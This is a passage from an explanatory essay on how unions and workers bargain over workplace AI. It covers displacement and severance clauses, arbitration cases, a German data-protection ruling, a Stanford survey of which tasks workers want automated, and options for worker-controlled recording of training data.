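The Illinois wording would not stop a university from leaving posts empty when people retire, and a firm could cut seven of the 40 clerks this way without dismissing anybody. The phrase "direct result" is also open to dispute, because an employer can usually point to another cause, such as falling enrolment. The bookshop's ban on displacement is broader, but a bookshop has less work that an agent could do.

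The Accenture contract instead makes job cuts slower and more expensive. Employees whose jobs are cut get 30 days' notice, then six weeks on full pay to look for other work. At the invoice clerks' $40 an hour, six weeks would cost $9,600 each, or $67,200 for seven people. The firm would recover that from saved salaries in less than two months, so the clause would help the clerks who left but do little to prevent the cut.

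Another section requires Accenture to assign the group's kind of work to its members even if the work is done with "new or modified processes or technology". The union could argue that this makes running and checking an agent its members' job. Accenture also keeps the right to eliminate any job or operation, except where the rest of the agreement limits that right. Nobody appears to have tested how the two provisions interact.

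Health workers have bargained over who makes decisions about AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement to include workers' views in AI decisions at Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

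Apart from the replica payments, none of these terms gives workers a share of what an AI system saves. Before maintenance costs, a clause giving the 40 clerks half of the invoice agent's value would pay each of them $3,020 in the first year, when that value is $241,600, and $4,895 in the second, when it is $391,600. The saving is hard to define, however. If only lower payroll counts, the clerks get nothing unless the number of posts falls, and those who stay gain when colleagues leave. If freed hours count as savings, the firm has to pay out money that it may not have made.

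### How workers enforce the terms

An employer that breaks a clause faces no consequences until somebody notices and complains. Under the Accenture contract, a complaint must come within ten working days of when the worker knew, or should have known, about the breach. If a meeting with management doesn't settle it, the union can take it to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The two sides share the cost equally. The arbitrator may not add to the contract's wording, and so cannot fill gaps in it. The union has also agreed not to strike while the contract runs. A recorder without a visible icon could go unnoticed for months, which is one reason unions ask for notice, even though notice alone doesn't prevent the recording.

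At least one union has enforced contract terms on AI through arbitration. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild brought a case against the news organisation Politico for introducing AI tools that bypassed safeguards in their contract. The arbitrator found a breach, and management later shut down two tools linked to inaccurate content, according to HR Leader. Misuse of an interaction log is harder to detect than this breach, which involved published text that anyone could read.

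The New York Times Tech Guild, which represents around 700 engineers, designers and analysts, filed grievances in 2026 over two internal AI tools that it says track and evaluate staff in breach of its contract. It also filed a legal charge accusing management of refusing to give it information about the company's use of AI, according to TechYes, which reposted a report by The Verge. These cases could show how well contract terms on monitoring protect workers once the software is already in use.

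In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 for loss of control over their data after their employer broke a works agreement. The company was testing the personnel software Workday. The agreement allowed it to load only a few details, such as names and work email addresses, but it also loaded salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. One award of that size would not deter a large company, though hundreds of employees could claim.

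Many works agreements bar employers from using monitoring data as evidence against staff. The same court had already weakened this term in 2023, when it ruled that an employer and a works council can't use such an agreement to stop a court from considering evidence. A works agreement can still limit what data the employer collects, which protects workers better than a rule about how the employer may use it afterwards.

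### Where bargaining failed

Employers often refuse to discuss AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, whose member unions represent 500,000 workers, as saying that employers were "flat out refusing to bargain AI language". Employers argue that nobody knows yet what AI is and that it is changing too fast. The argument has some merit, since terms fixed for three years could soon be out of date, but it supports shorter contracts or an agreed date for reopening the subject. Braunwarth's own union of film and theatre workers, IATSE Local 891, has had a definition of AI and some protections in its contract for years.

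Ontario's public-sector unions have met similar resistance, including in an arbitration ruling, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

A contract protects only the workers who are still employed when it takes effect. In June 2023, 118 Google Help workers voted to form a union. Google laid off all but 40 of them soon afterwards, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, and 26 remained when the contract with Accenture was ready. The layoffs may have had causes other than the union vote, but nearly four-fifths of the people who voted for the union never benefited from the contract's keystroke ban.

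Meta's American employees had no union and no contract. Their petition helped win some concessions, but Meta decided what to offer and could withdraw it. In Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026), labour observers say that unions in contract talks now prioritise terms against mass layoffs caused by AI and overly broad surveillance. A worker without a union would have to ask for such terms alone, and the employer can usually refuse because it needs only one good recording.

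### Letting workers choose the tasks

A firm can also look for tasks to automate by asking the people who do them, which avoids some of these conflicts. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University surveyed workers about computer-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does. Between January and May 2025, they asked people in those occupations how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Participants first talked about their work in a short spoken interview and considered whether they enjoyed the task and feared for their job. The final data covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

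Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average score above 3. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable answers, was that automation would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. Some people in that sector were happy for AI to handle tedious workflow but didn't want it to create content.

The 46.1% figure overstates enthusiasm, because a 3 on the scale means "moderately" and only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more. There were also at most about eight ratings per task on average (7,016 ratings, before the researchers removed some participants, across 844 tasks), so many tasks that scored just above 3 could easily have scored just below it with different participants.

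Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task, and sorted the tasks by the experts' ratings and the workers' wishes. Tasks that AI can do fall into a "green light" zone if workers want to hand them over and a "red light" zone if workers want to keep them. Tasks that AI can't yet do are split into two zones in the same way. The experts' and workers' ratings were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.17, so a firm that automates whatever is technically possible will often choose work that its staff would rather keep. The researchers matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers don't want automation.

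Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, so many tasks have probably moved into the "red light" and "green light" zones, and the disagreement may have grown. Workers' preferences may also have changed.

Employers can object that workers misjudge how long their tasks take and may name the tasks they dislike instead of the ones that cost most. If the invoice clerks said an invoice takes six minutes when it takes four, the estimated first-year value of the agent would rise from $241,600 to $540,800. Workers also have a reason to protect tasks that keep them employed. In the Stanford data, they were less willing to hand over tasks when they worried about losing their job (a correlation of −0.22), and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back honest answers.

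The last objection also applies to recordings, since workers can hold back when they are recorded. The other objections are stronger, since a log measures time and frequency far better than memory does. But a firm can ask the clerks which tasks to hand over, then record only those tasks for long enough to time them. This would collect much less data than recording everyone would, and the clerks would know why they were being recorded.

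Interviews combined with demonstrations also reveal things that a log can't contain. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, visited 16 workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each and had them show how they used AI systems. Bankers had to explain software's loan decisions to customers but couldn't change them. An interaction log would show only that the banker had opened the decision and sent it on. In similar interviews, the invoice clerks might want to settle who answers to the supplier when the agent pays the wrong amount. Interviewing all 40 clerks for an hour and a half each would cost $2,400 in wages, less than 2% of the cost of building the agent.

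With worker-controlled recording, the recorder stays off until the worker starts it, and the worker can check the file before anybody else sees it. Meta's pause button, by contrast, left recording on unless an employee acted. The worker can also leave out private messages and explain unusual steps. The firm gets a less complete picture, because people tend to record tidy cases and may leave out rare exceptions and embarrassing workarounds. It can reduce this problem by asking for specific cases, such as an invoice that didn't match its order.

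The firm could instead pay for recordings as a separate job. Cullen and colleagues asked about a rule that would bar employers from training AI on the by-products of ordinary work and require them to hire people to produce training data. About 46% liked the idea and 8% opposed it. Paid recording makes the purpose plain and gives people a real chance to decline, but it has the same weakness as individual ownership, because the firm needs only one clerk to accept the fee. A fee that the whole department negotiates and shares would avoid this, but the clerks who object most would have only one vote each.
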